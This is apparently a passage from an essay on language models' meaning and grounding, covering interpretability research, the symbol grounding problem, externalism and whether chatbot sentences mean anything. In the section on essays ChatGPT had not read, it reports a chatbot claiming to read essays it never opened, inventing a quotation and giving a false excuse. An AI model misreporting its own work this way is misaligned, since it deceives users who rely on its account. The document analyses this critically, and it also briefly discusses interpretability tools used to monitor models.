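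The network learned this general method only when training included a penalty for large parameters, which discouraged keeping a memorised table of answers. The researchers deleted parts of the network at different stages of training and showed that the general method had been forming gradually while accuracy on new sums was still low. Accuracy improved suddenly when the penalty removed the memorised answers.

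Large models rarely depend on a single method. A Claude 3.5 model added 36 and 59 by using one mechanism to estimate that the sum was near 92 and another to work out that it ended in 5, which together gave 95. It completed "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" by using one pathway that made every sport more likely and another, triggered by the name, that made basketball more likely and other sports less likely.

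Researchers have found a circuit, or group of components that work together, that follows the logical form of an argument. But cruder mechanisms that respond to plausibility sometimes override it. As a result, models are less likely to accept "All apples are vegetations, all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than an argument of much the same form about edible fruit.

Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and compare it to a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise and seldom consult each other. They concede that people use rules of thumb too, but say people can also override them and look for the fewest principles that explain the most. This may overstate how well people reason, since they also tend to judge arguments by whether they like the conclusion. Still, a correct answer from a model doesn't show which mechanism produced it. A model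 may have the general rule for one question and only a shortcut for the next, even when the two look alike to the person asking.

The mechanisms that language models use for recall and for logical reasoning are at least partly separable. Merullo and colleagues (2025) removed the parts of a model that mattered for only a few inputs. The model then recited much less text word for word and answered fewer factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning remained largely intact.

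### Smells, textures and movements

Text describes some aspects of the world better than others. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rate about 4,400 words. The human ratings came from two large surveys. In one, people rated qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a thing is. In the other, they rated how strongly they experience it through each sense and how much they use their hands, feet or other body parts in dealing with it. The researchers put the same questions to several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

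The models agreed with people most closely on features that involve neither the senses nor movement, less on sensory features, and least on features that involve bodily action. People often write about funerals being sad, so a model can learn this from text, but they write much less about what their feet do when they climb a ladder.

Models also trained on images came closer to people, mainly on visual features, but still had much room for improvement on touch, smell and movement. These models often differ from text-only ones in size and other aspects of training too, so the images may not explain all of the improvement. Another 2025 study, by Changde Du and colleagues, collected 4.7 million judgments from models about which of three objects was the odd one out. Most of the dimensions behind the choices were easy to name, such as whether something is an animal or food, and a model trained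 on both images and text matched human choices better than a text-only one.

Both studies rely on models' answers, so a low score could mean that a model lacks the information or that the question fails to elicit it. Late in 2025, Sophie Wang and colleagues found that telling a text-only model to imagine seeing or hearing a scene made its activations more like those of networks trained on images or sound. Text-trained models evidently have some sensory structure even when an ordinary question doesn't elicit it. Jin and Rinard's robot existed only in a grid of symbols, so the text left out no sensory information about it.

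### How researchers judge these methods

Researchers who study models' internals have become less hopeful of explaining them completely. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, confidence in lists of features had faded by 2024 and 2025. Teams that analysed the same model produced different lists, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure progress.

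In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire is much more optimistic. He thinks the field gave up too early on single neurons, the units that produce the activations. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which many took as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts into single neurons. Cammarata argues that it responds to pointed shapes. According to the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a sample of 500.

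He also gives a preliminary figure of about 90% for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so they shouldn't be read as a jump from one to the other. Nanda, who now works at Google DeepMind, doubts that knowing a neuron's main meaning will give a complete picture, since the neuron may do something else in combination with others.

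*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a change of direction at Anthropic similar to DeepMind's. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of a network's mechanisms, but now prioritizes work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss something important.

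Tools that turn a model's activations into words have proved more practical than a complete account of its mechanisms, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them. One such tool, the J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey 2026, *Circuits Updates*), reads out the concepts a model represents at its middle layers and often picks up the intermediate steps of its reasoning. Lindsey's team does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

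The Othello result still holds, because it rests on a comparison with an untrained network and on interventions with a clear right answer. The doubts are about complete inventories of what a model represents. Without such an inventory, nobody can conclude that a model doesn't represent something just because researchers haven't found the representation.

### Tracking and grasping

The Othello network is close to a direct test of premise 3, the claim that a system cannot grasp what the theory it is built on leaves out. Its training loss depended only on the probabilities it gave to the names of squares and made no reference to discs or a board. Training still produced internal states that tracked the discs, because the legal moves depend on where the discs are, and a network that tracks them predicts moves better. Tracking how things are also improves prediction of ordinary text wherever the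 next word depends on it. A training objective that ignores meaning can therefore produce states that track what the text is about, and premise 3 is false if grasping something just means tracking and using it in this way.

A critic can reply that understanding takes more than representation. A thermostat meets all three conditions for representing the temperature of a room. Anyone can read the temperature from the bend of its metal strip, bending the strip by hand turns the heating on, and the device uses the bend to control the heating. Yet few people would say that a thermostat grasps what cold is. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that understanding consists of connections, and that the strip connects with only one switch while a model's features connect with thousands of other features.

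Searle would not accept that answer, because the man in his room could run the Othello network by hand without ever learning that there was a game. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* similarly separates describing a system "as if" it had goals or made inferences from the question of whether it really understands. The experiments can't settle this disagreement, because both sides can accept every measurement.

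The critic can also question what the network tracks. Most of its training games came from a program and were never played on a physical board, and its internal states would fit a game played with coloured cushions on theatre seats equally well.

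## How words connect to things

Something besides the pattern of moves must determine whether the Othello network's states are about discs or cushions, and the same question arises about what words refer to. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols inside a machine could be about things without a person to interpret them. He called this the symbol grounding problem.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells Stevan Harnad's example of a learner who knows no language and has to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Every definition is made of more Chinese words, so the learner can look up words for years without finding out that one of them stands for horses.

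Only some words need their own link to the world. In the blog post *Vector Grounding?*, Harnad (2023) says that a person who already knows around 1,000 suitable words can learn the rest of a dictionary from its definitions. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a book. The starting words can't come from the dictionary, and Harnad says they come from being able to recognise and handle the things they name. He thinks a robot might be able to do this, whereas Searle thought that adding a camera and legs to a program would make no difference.

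### Perception, information and practice

People use "grounding" for several different connections. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, separate three:

- Perceptual grounding connects a word with what someone sees, feels and does. Knowing the word "grasp" includes knowing how it feels to close one's fingers around something.
- Causal-informational grounding is a reliable channel from a thing to whatever represents it, like the channel from fire to smoke.
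- Social grounding comes from taking part in a community's practice of giving and asking for reasons. Anyone who says that snow is white can be asked how they know.

A direct causal link to things and the ability to talk about them can each exist without the other. A person born blind can discuss colours sensibly and answer for what they say about them without having seen one. A tide gauge has an excellent causal link to the sea but takes no part in conversation.

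Coelho Mollo and Millière have a longer list, but they think most of it doesn't address Harnad's problem. Connecting the word "horse" to a stored image, other words or a database entry only connects one representation to another. It doesn't explain how any of them comes to be about horses. They call the missing connection referential grounding, and they make the same criticism of Harnad's 1990 proposal, which linked symbols to stored sensory patterns. Harnad answers that by grounding he means a capacity to deal with actual horses, and that a stored pattern is only part of that capacity.

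### From symbols to vectors

A language model computes with vectors, and training arranges those vectors in a meaningful way. In a 2022 experiment that Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, researchers showed GPT-3 some colour words with the codes for the amounts of red, green and blue that make each colour on a screen. The model then did well at giving the codes for colour words that were not among the examples. Its vectors for colour words were apparently arranged much as the colours themselves are.

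Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a similar arrangement doesn't connect a model's words to things, because similar arrangements are easy to find and one arrangement can match many things. They restate the question as whether a model's lists of numbers are about anything beyond patterns in text, and call this the vector grounding problem.

One account of how words connect to things borrows two conditions from teleosemantics, the view that a state's content depends on its function. An internal state has to carry information about a thing, and selection or learning has to have kept the state because it carries that information.

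They think text can meet the condition about information. Most people who write about fire have encountered it, and that experience shapes what they write. The model's link to fire is indirect, but so are many of the links between people and the things they think about. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can still think about it.

Selection is harder, because next-token prediction rewards a model only for predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière look to a later stage of training, in which people rank several answers to the same prompt, partly by how truthful they are. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and a training program then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well. If "uranium is a metal" ranks above "uranium is a gas", the states that helped produce the better answer are kept partly because of what uranium is like.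 Those states then have the function of tracking uranium, and they misrepresent it when they lead to a false answer. More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that prediction alone can sometimes give states such functions in a narrow domain with strict rules, such as a board game.

They caution that none of this amounts to understanding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reasonably asks why the result would then matter. The result would at least help distinguish false statements from meaningless ones. If a model's states are about uranium, a hallucination about uranium is an error, but without that connection it would be a string of characters that a reader happens to find wrong.

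### Contact at second hand

The philosophy student Florin Cojocariu thinks the argument fails at the condition about selection. A frog whose cells fail to pick out flies goes hungry, so selection depends on the flies themselves. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) points out that a language model in training encounters a person's verdict on a sentence about uranium, never uranium itself. On his view, the raters are in contact with the world, and the model is selected for producing text that satisfies them.

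The objection has some force when raters are wrong. Suppose they all believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and they reward the model for saying so. The model's states misrepresent the wall if their function is to track facts about it, but they work correctly if their function is to track what raters accept. The history of training fits both descriptions. But the frog's evolutionary history also leaves it unclear whether its states are about flies or small dark moving things. So the example makes it uncertain what the model's states are about, but doesn't show that they are about nothing.

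Cojocariu also distinguishes between having a history of contact with a thing and being coupled to it now. The frog's cells fire while the fly is there and stop when it leaves. No actual fire controls a model's states in this way. He imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. For them, "outside" soon comes to suggest deadly vacuum, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air. He compares the model to a map of Earth carried to Mars.

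The comparison seems to work against his argument, because a map of Earth is still about Earth when somebody unfolds it on Mars, which is why it is useless there. The prediction is also doubtful, since people on Earth have written a great deal about the air on Mars, and a model whose prompt says its users are on Mars can draw on all of it. The example does show that a model doesn't adjust to changes unless somebody tells it about them.

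Harnad has a better objection. He accepts that people learn about things they have never encountered, as a blind person learns about colour from what others say. But they understand those words through other words, which they have connected with their own experience. Someone who has never seen uranium, for example, has handled metal and felt heat. A model trained only on text has no words that it has connected with experience, so all of its grounding would have to be indirect.

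The disagreement is therefore about whether every representation in a system can depend on somebody else's contact with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think it can. They ask whether a model's states are about things at all, and they treat how the states came to be that way, with or without people's help, as a separate question. Harnad asks the more demanding question of whether words mean anything *to* the model.

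### Reference through other people's words

People can refer to Aristotle by name even though they have never met him and may know almost nothing about him. According to the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, this is because each speaker picked up the name from earlier speakers, in a chain that leads back to Aristotle himself. The view is called externalism because it holds that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

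In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply it to language models. They imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Meanwhile Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because the proof was Kurt Gödel's.

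Everything Luke has heard about Peano comes from a very short article, and his one substantial belief about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Luke's word "Peano" still refers to Peano, because he got it from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If reference depended on accurate beliefs or on being able to tell the two men apart, his word would refer to Gödel or to nobody.

Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but someone who points at an elm and calls it a beech has still said something false. Putnam's explanation is that speakers leave it to experts to settle which trees the words refer to.

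Suppose a language model learns from the line that Luke read and produces the same false sentence. If Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke had no contact with him, then lack of contact alone doesn't stop the model's word from referring to him too. Whether it does depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have settled this, but they think a chatbot's ordinary-looking use of language is evidence that it belongs, and that the obvious objections are weaker than they seem. For instance, membership may require drawing the usual inferences from a word, but those inferences rely on connections among words, which language models handle best. Critics can still reply that deferring to a community requires an intention to do so.

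Cappelen and Dever had already defended an externalist account of AI in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), though they thought existing versions of externalism were too closely tailored to human beings. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary bank program that gives a customer called Lucie a score of 550, which leads the bank to deny her a mortgage. Lucie asks what makes that number an assessment of her credit. She can't find out from the calculations, because the same untrained network, given other training data, could have become a program that assesses people's politics. Cappelen and Dever start their answer from the program's causal history.

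Externalism also explains why the measures of information theory don't capture reference. Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, people on Earth used "water" for H₂O, and people on Twin Earth used it for XYZ. If each planet trained a language model on its own writings from that period, the two sets of writings could match letter for letter, so the models could have the same parameters and the same loss. Yet if the models' words refer at all, "water" refers to H₂O in Earth's model and to XYZ in Twin Earth's.

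The difference between the two models lies in where their text came from, not in anything inside them. So a system can have a property that is not part of its training objective, because the training data supply it. Likewise, when a reader who has learned English from text alone writes "left", the word refers to left, even though the reader can't tell which side that is.

This kind of reference is so easy to achieve that it proves little about understanding. Luke refers to Peano even though he is wrong about nearly everything that matters. A model whose word "storm" refers to storms might be just as badly informed, and externalism gives no reason to think it grasps what storms are.

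### The argument that models only borrow

Floridi and colleagues accept that language models often get things right and offer a different explanation. They compare two routes to an answer. A person with a question consults texts and interprets them. The user of a language model types a prompt, the model computes an output, and the user interprets that. Each route ends in a set of propositions. The model succeeds if its set contains nothing that is missing from the person's:

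P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here *h* is the situation of the person asking. A person with reliable books can answer that the main inputs of photosynthesis are light, carbon dioxide and water. "Light and carbon dioxide" passes the test, although it is incomplete. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" fails because soil is not in that person's answer. A refusal to answer always passes because it counts as the empty set, which is a subset of every set.

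The diagram of these routes has one more arrow, for experience, which runs from people straight to the world. The model has no such arrow. Floridi and colleagues reason as follows:

1. People have grounded the texts they write, through perception, causal contact and social practice.
2. A model learns only patterns in those texts, so it learns how people describe things and not how things are.
3. Users supply the interpretation when they read the output.
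4. Whatever meaning the output has therefore comes from people, and the model has got around the grounding problem without solving it.

The argument is weakest in the move to its last step. They sum it up as "inheritance is not possession", but someone who inherits a house owns it. By their own account, writers can become connected with Paris by reading reliable documents as well as by visiting the city. They need to explain why reading can connect a person, but not a model, with Paris.

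They could answer, with Harnad, that the reader has walked down other streets, and that people can hold the reader accountable for what the reader says. These differences are real, but they concern perception and social practice and don't change the causal link through the documents. A model could lack perceptual and social grounding and still have causal grounding.

The mathematics doesn't settle whether a model's words connect to the world either. Floridi and colleagues chose to draw the model's route without an arrow for experience, and they define interpretation as something the user does. An externalist could accept every formula and still add an arrow from the world, through human writers, to the model.

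The argument about checking is stronger. A model that has only text can't compare that text with the world, so if most sources repeat a mistake, it has little basis for departing from them. This limits how well the model can correct itself, whatever its words refer to.

### What cameras, tools and bodies add

If the externalists are right, a system can refer to storms without being able to tell when one is happening. Suppose the island weather station lets a text-only language model choose its daily word. The model was trained on countless descriptions of storms, and on the externalist view its word "storm" refers to storms. But it receives no information about today's weather. At best, it can send "calm" on half of all days and the other words in their usual proportions, so the mutual information between its word and the weather is zero.

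Connecting the model to a wind gauge and a barometer changes this without any further training. If the readings are good enough to identify the weather every time, the word and the weather can share the full 1.75 bits. Floridi and colleagues would not count this as grounding, because they treat whatever a tool returns as more content for the model to process. But they define content as something people have written, and nobody writes the reading on a wind gauge, which depends on the wind even though people built the instrument.

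A model trained on photographs and captions can also learn to tell a rough sea from a flat one. In a 2025 experiment described by Floridi and colleagues, Wu and colleagues gave models a scene as text or as a picture and measured the surprisal of the matching word. The right scene lowered the surprisal by more than could be explained by how often the words occur together. The researchers traced the effect to particular components in the middle layers, and disabling some of these made the predictions worse.

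Floridi and colleagues reply that the model has only connected words with pixels, which are another representation. By that standard, people would have no contact with the world either, since the brain also receives only signals, as in Choe's dark room.

A better reason for caution about images is that they make the training records richer but don't let the world correct the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and does over a lifetime. Engineers train a model on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The model would connect "storm" with the sight of waves and the movements of someone running for shelter, which is far more than a text-only model could do. But it would still be predicting records of other people's contact with the world.

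The effect of training an AI system on action depends on whether it learns from the results of its actions. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model broke spoken requests into steps and a separate controller moved the robot. Nobody retrained the language model when the robot failed, so its words were no more closely connected to cups and tables than before. Looking back on their paper in 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast such systems with newer ones, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and the π-series from the company Physical Intelligence. Developers train these on images, language, and the robot's position and movements together. Some of their internal states survive training because they help the robot choose actions that succeed.

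If the station's model also closed the harbour gates, it could be trained on whether the boats come through undamaged. If it mistook a storm for a calm day, any damage to the boats would be used to correct it, with no rater's opinion in between. Cojocariu's complaint about borrowed contact would then no longer apply, although he would add that the model, unlike the frog, doesn't go hungry. Floridi and colleagues say a partial solution would need a system that forms its own causal connections with the world, even limited ones, and this model would come close. They deny that present robots qualify, because robots process sensor data without experiencing anything. That makes experience the requirement, and they admit that philosophers still dispute whether a richer connection between sensing and acting could ever be enough.

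A harbour controller would have direct grounding for very few words. Harnad's figure suggests that 1,000 might be enough, but he worked with dictionaries and readers who already understood the definitions. His robot would also have to act on its own and be indistinguishable from a person over a lifetime. Closing gates doesn't make the model answerable to anyone for what it says, so it adds nothing to social grounding.

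Contact with the world also doesn't guarantee that a machine categorises things as people do. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the content of a model's states may be partly or wholly alien, because its training differs so much from human learning. The harbour model might learn to track a fall in pressure together with a swell from the west, which nearly always means a storm on this island. It would seem to use the word "storm" correctly for years. If it were moved to a harbour that faces east, it might leave the gates open in a gale.

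## Whether a chatbot's sentences mean anything

A word can refer to storms even when nobody is using it to warn anyone. When a chatbot outputs "A storm is coming", there are three different questions to ask:

- Does the sentence have a meaning, so that it can be true or false?
- Does the chatbot mean anything by it?
- Do the chatbot and its reader communicate?

What a sentence means can differ from what its speaker means, even when only people are involved. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, imagine a doctor who texts "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a nurse instead of to the doctor's child. The nurse gives a patient a test at four and can fairly claim to have followed instructions. The sentence had a meaning, although the doctor didn't mean to tell the nurse anything. Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, describes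 a speaker who means more than her sentence does. Adrien asks whether Joe brought beer to the party, and Pauline answers, "He forgot his wallet." She means that Joe brought no beer, but her sentence means only that he forgot his wallet.

### Essays that ChatGPT had not read

In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published screenshots of a conversation with ChatGPT that Stone and Stojnić analyse at length. She had asked it to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked how it would know which were best, ChatGPT replied that it would read them "the same way an editor or agent would". She sent a link to the first essay, and ChatGPT called it "a stunning piece".

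Later she noticed that a reply about another essay left out Madonna and Instagram, and she asked whether ChatGPT was really reading. It said it was reading every word and quoted a line about Instagram that she had never written. When she objected, it apologised and said it could usually read posts on the website Medium but had failed to open one on Substack, though it hadn't read the Medium essays either.

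Most people would call these replies false, but only a sentence with a meaning can be false. Stone and Stojnić set out three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true:

1. Chatbots' sentences have meanings.
2. A sentence has a meaning only if whoever produces it has suitable communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no such intentions.

Each of the three claims has opponents. In their review of the field, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes over these systems to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Their explanation fits this dispute well, since people who agree on every fact about Guinzburg's conversation can still disagree about which claim to give up.

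### Which bat is stuck in the window

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, give up claim 1. In their main example, Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she is talking about a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. If so, her intention determines what her sentence means, even though nobody around her has recognised it.

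Many sentences without an ambiguous noun can also be understood in more than one way. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing either woman's glasses. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a 130 cm five-year-old if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds. More generally, any string of letters could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a word has a meaning on a given occasion only if its user intends to speak one of them.

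They don't expect people to think about conventions every time they speak, because an intention can be implicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the cricket bat. If the belief that leads her to say "bat" contains the first concept, she means the animal.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking that language models lack even implicit intentions:

- Tokenizers cut text up for efficiency, and the pieces often don't match units of meaning.
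- A model represents "bat" by the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about.
- The same type of network can process proteins or brain scans, so nothing inside it marks its numbers as standing for language.
- Developers train models to predict tokens from start to finish, so any beliefs a model has are about tokens.

These reasons are weaker than they look. People also have to find the words in an unbroken stream of sound, where "I want a racket" and "I want to rack it" can be identical. The claim about vectors holds only for the stored vector that a model starts from, because later layers adjust it to the context. Nerve impulses aren't labelled as language either. The last reason repeats premise 3 of the argument from information theory, and the Othello network counts against it, because that network learned only to predict the names of squares, yet it kept track of the discs.

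Hattiangadi and Schoubye define an implicit intention as a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, which also makes the question partly experimental. Researchers could look for a representation of flying mammals that leads a model to write "bat", much as they found one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would answer that any set of vectors is open to countless interpretations. That may be true, but so are the patterns in Sita's brain, and whatever makes those patterns about bats might also make a model's vectors about bats.

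### Borrowed meaning and ersatz meaning

An externalist can object that a model might borrow its meanings from the people who wrote its training text, as Luke did with the name "Peano". Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that borrowing happens. If Sita overhears the sentence about the bat, doesn't know which kind the speaker meant, and reports that someone said a bat was stuck in the window, the first speaker's intention fixes what "bat" means in her report.

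But they think that borrowing also requires an intention. In an example they take from Kripke, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it for the emperor. Deferring to English speakers in general also wouldn't settle which kind of bat is in the window, since English speakers use the word for both.

Lederman and Mahowald suggested in 2024 that a model's output might have derived meaning, much as a photocopy of a book does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a photocopier preserves what the author wrote, while a model is sensitive only to patterns in text. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but very different meanings. If its writings had the same statistics as ours, a model trained on them would have the same parameters as one trained on ours.

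This is true, but externalists already accept the same point about Twin Earth. A model's words can mean something even if its parameters don't determine what they mean.

If a chatbot's outputs are meaningless, their usefulness needs explaining. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly and a chatbot outputs "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, "bat" has no meaning in this sentence, but the reader treats the text as if a competent, cooperative speaker had written it. The reader takes "bat" to be the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant and plainly false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what the reader supplies "ersatz meaning", and they think people can gain real knowledge from it.

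This explains why readers choose the interpretation they do, but not why the sentence is so often true on that interpretation. If ants happened to trace a sentence about bats in the sand, a reader could interpret it just as charitably but would have no reason to believe it. The difference must have something to do with how the chatbot learned from people who knew about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a chatbot's output isn't testimony, so nobody can know something because a chatbot told them. They leave open how people do come to know things by using one.

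### Slips of the tongue

Stone and Stojnić reject claim 2, which they think is false of people too. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but instead says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The contestant loses the point, even if everyone can tell it was a slip. The sentence was false, so it had a meaning, although the contestant never intended to use the word "rats".

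Stone and Stojnić start from psychologists' models of how people produce words. In these models, a thought activates an entry in a mental dictionary, the activation spreads to related entries, and the most active entry sets off the steps that lead to speech. Sometimes the wrong entry is the most active, and a person who wanted to say "tennis racket" says "tennis bat". In Stone and Stojnić's view, the most active entry determines which word the person has used, and the word's history and the conventions of the language determine what it means. For example, "racket" in the sporting sense and "racket" in the sense of noise are two words that happen to look alike. The first goes back through French to Arabic, and the second began as an imitation of a sound.

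This also explains Sita's mistake at the window. She selected the word for the animal, so her sentence is false whether or not her intention plays any part. The bat example therefore doesn't favour either view.

Stone and Stojnić argue that language models select words in a similar enough way. During training, a model's vectors for "racket" move apart because some occurrences are near "tennis" and "serve" and others are near "din" and "awful". Other researchers have found that models distinguish word senses and connect them with particular grammatical patterns. The words also have the right history, since the model learned them from people who were using them. The model need not intend to follow any convention, just as a chess program makes moves in chess without intending to obey the rules.

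Pronouns are harder, because many philosophers think that only the speaker's intention can determine who "she" refers to. Stone and Stojnić reply that rules of language determine this much more than people realise. They cite the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." It would make sense if "her" referred to Thatcher, yet people hear a mistake, as though the speaker had called Reagan "her". In a parallel sentence like this, the pronoun has to refer to whoever was in the same position in the first half, whatever the speaker had in mind.

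The rules may not be enough to determine whom a pronoun refers to. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz is reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if the sentence is listing what people did to him. A rule picks out the person once the connection between the two halves is settled. For a chatbot, either the surrounding text or the model's own processing would have to settle that connection, and Stone and Stojnić do not work out which.

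Someone who thinks meaning requires intentions can also say that slips are exceptions in a practice where people mostly mean what they say. Stone and Stojnić can agree that such a practice exists, because on their view people gave the words their history. They only have to deny that every new producer of a sentence needs its own intentions.

On this view, the standard for meaning is deliberately low. Sentences from a simple program that stitched together passages of other people's writing would meet it too. The first of the three questions is therefore easy to answer, but the answer gives no evidence about whether ChatGPT has a mind or means anything by its sentences.

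### ChatGPT as an agent

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, give up claim 3. They argue that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that has beliefs and desires, makes plans and acts on them. Their view is far bolder than the modest inflationism of Grzankowski and colleagues, though they set consciousness aside.

The argument starts from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands and answers the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. It then links answering to other mental capacities. Anything that reliably answers questions on a topic knows something about the topic, and whatever it knows, it also believes. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Anyone who accepts these links and grants that ChatGPT answers questions must therefore also grant it knowledge, beliefs, intentions and goals,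 which amount to most of a mind.

Cappelen and Dever offer these connections as strong evidence, not as definitions. When Jones is standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand, people conclude that he is the murderer, even though an innocent man could be holding a knife. Similarly, Cappelen and Dever think the Chinese room and the octopus show at most that a system could answer questions without understanding them, which leaves open whether ChatGPT is such a system.

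The argument depends almost entirely on the first observation. Cappelen and Dever defend it by arguing that people detect minds with well over 99% accuracy. Hardly anyone thinks that the pavement has beliefs or that the neighbours have none. Cappelen and Dever regard ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turned users' statements into questions, as at most a brief exception. But Bonard recalls that the secretary of its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, had watched him work on the program for months and still asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. People also built up their record in a world where anything that could hold a conversation was a person, so it is little evidence that they are right about chatbots.

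Cappelen and Dever are more persuasive about errors. An old version of ChatGPT described a man who had crossed the English Channel on foot in 1975, then explained, when they asked, that this was impossible. They point out that a wrong answer is still an answer. Eight-year-olds also contradict themselves and make things up, but nobody concludes that they have no beliefs.

They also dispute the idea, from Hattiangadi and Schoubye's account of ersatz meaning, that people only pretend that chatbots answer them. People can change what they are pretending, as when a child decides that a broom is now a dragon and not a horse, but no reader can decide that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" is a question about films. This is a good objection to the word "pretend", but Hattiangadi and Schoubye could drop the word and say that readers supply the meaning automatically, as they would with the ants' tracks.

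Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever never explain what a communicative intention in ChatGPT would be. A communicative intention is an intention to get a particular thought across, but later training rewards whole texts according to what raters tend to prefer, and a text can score well whatever thought it expresses. A possible reply, found in Bonard's paper, is that a model that learns to complete people's text might acquire the intermediate goal of working out what the writer wants to convey, because this helps it complete the text. He presents this as a possibility that the training objective alone doesn't rule out, and it would still need evidence.

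### What counts as communicating

In a broad sense that biologists use, communication is any exchange of information in which both the sending and the receiving were designed for that purpose. Bonard thinks it trivial that people and chatbots communicate in this sense. Grice used a narrower sense. Suppose Ludo secretly leaves Merel's handkerchief at the scene of a murder so that a detective will think she did it. Even if this works, Ludo hasn't communicated that she did it, because he is hiding his intention. But if the detective asks who did it, and Ludo looks him in the eye and throws down the handkerchief, Ludo has communicated that it was Merel without saying a word.

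Communication of this kind requires each side to recognise what the other openly intends. It also lets people mean more than their words do. For example, because Adrien expects Pauline's answer to be relevant, he can work out that there is no beer.

Bonard proposes a three-step test of whether an AI system can do this. Researchers would use the best theory to identify the mental abilities such communication requires, find or design behavioural tests for those abilities, and give the tests to the system. Results like a person's would be evidence of genuine communication. Existing tests cover abilities such as tracking another person's false beliefs and working out what a speaker like Pauline means. The results he reports, from 2023, were mostly poor, but the models tested are long out of date.

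An advantage of the method is that it doesn't require understanding a network's inner workings. However, as Bonard acknowledges, it relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain part in causing behaviour and other mental states, so Searle would reject the results. Even a functionalist would have to check that a system hadn't passed by using a shortcut, as BERT did on its test of arguments.

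In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence*, the sociologist Elena Esposito rejects the usual idea that communication requires participants to end up sharing a thought. As she describes Shannon and Weaver's picture, communication succeeds when some of what the sender had in mind reaches the receiver. She prefers the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's account, in which no thoughts pass from one person to another. Readers of an article instead use it to produce their own thoughts, which depend on their history and interests and are never the same as the writer's.

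If so, one partner in communication need not have thoughts. Esposito argues that algorithms understand nothing of what they process, but they rework what people have written into replies that other people can use. A translation program can produce good English from Chinese even though neither the program nor its programmers know Chinese. She thinks such systems began to succeed when developers stopped trying to imitate human intelligence.

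A shuffled pack of tarot cards also prompts people to have thoughts of their own, so Esposito needs some way to exclude it. She can point out that a chatbot tailors its reply to the user's request and that often nobody has formulated that reply before. That is why she regards the algorithm itself, rather than the people who wrote its training text, as the partner.

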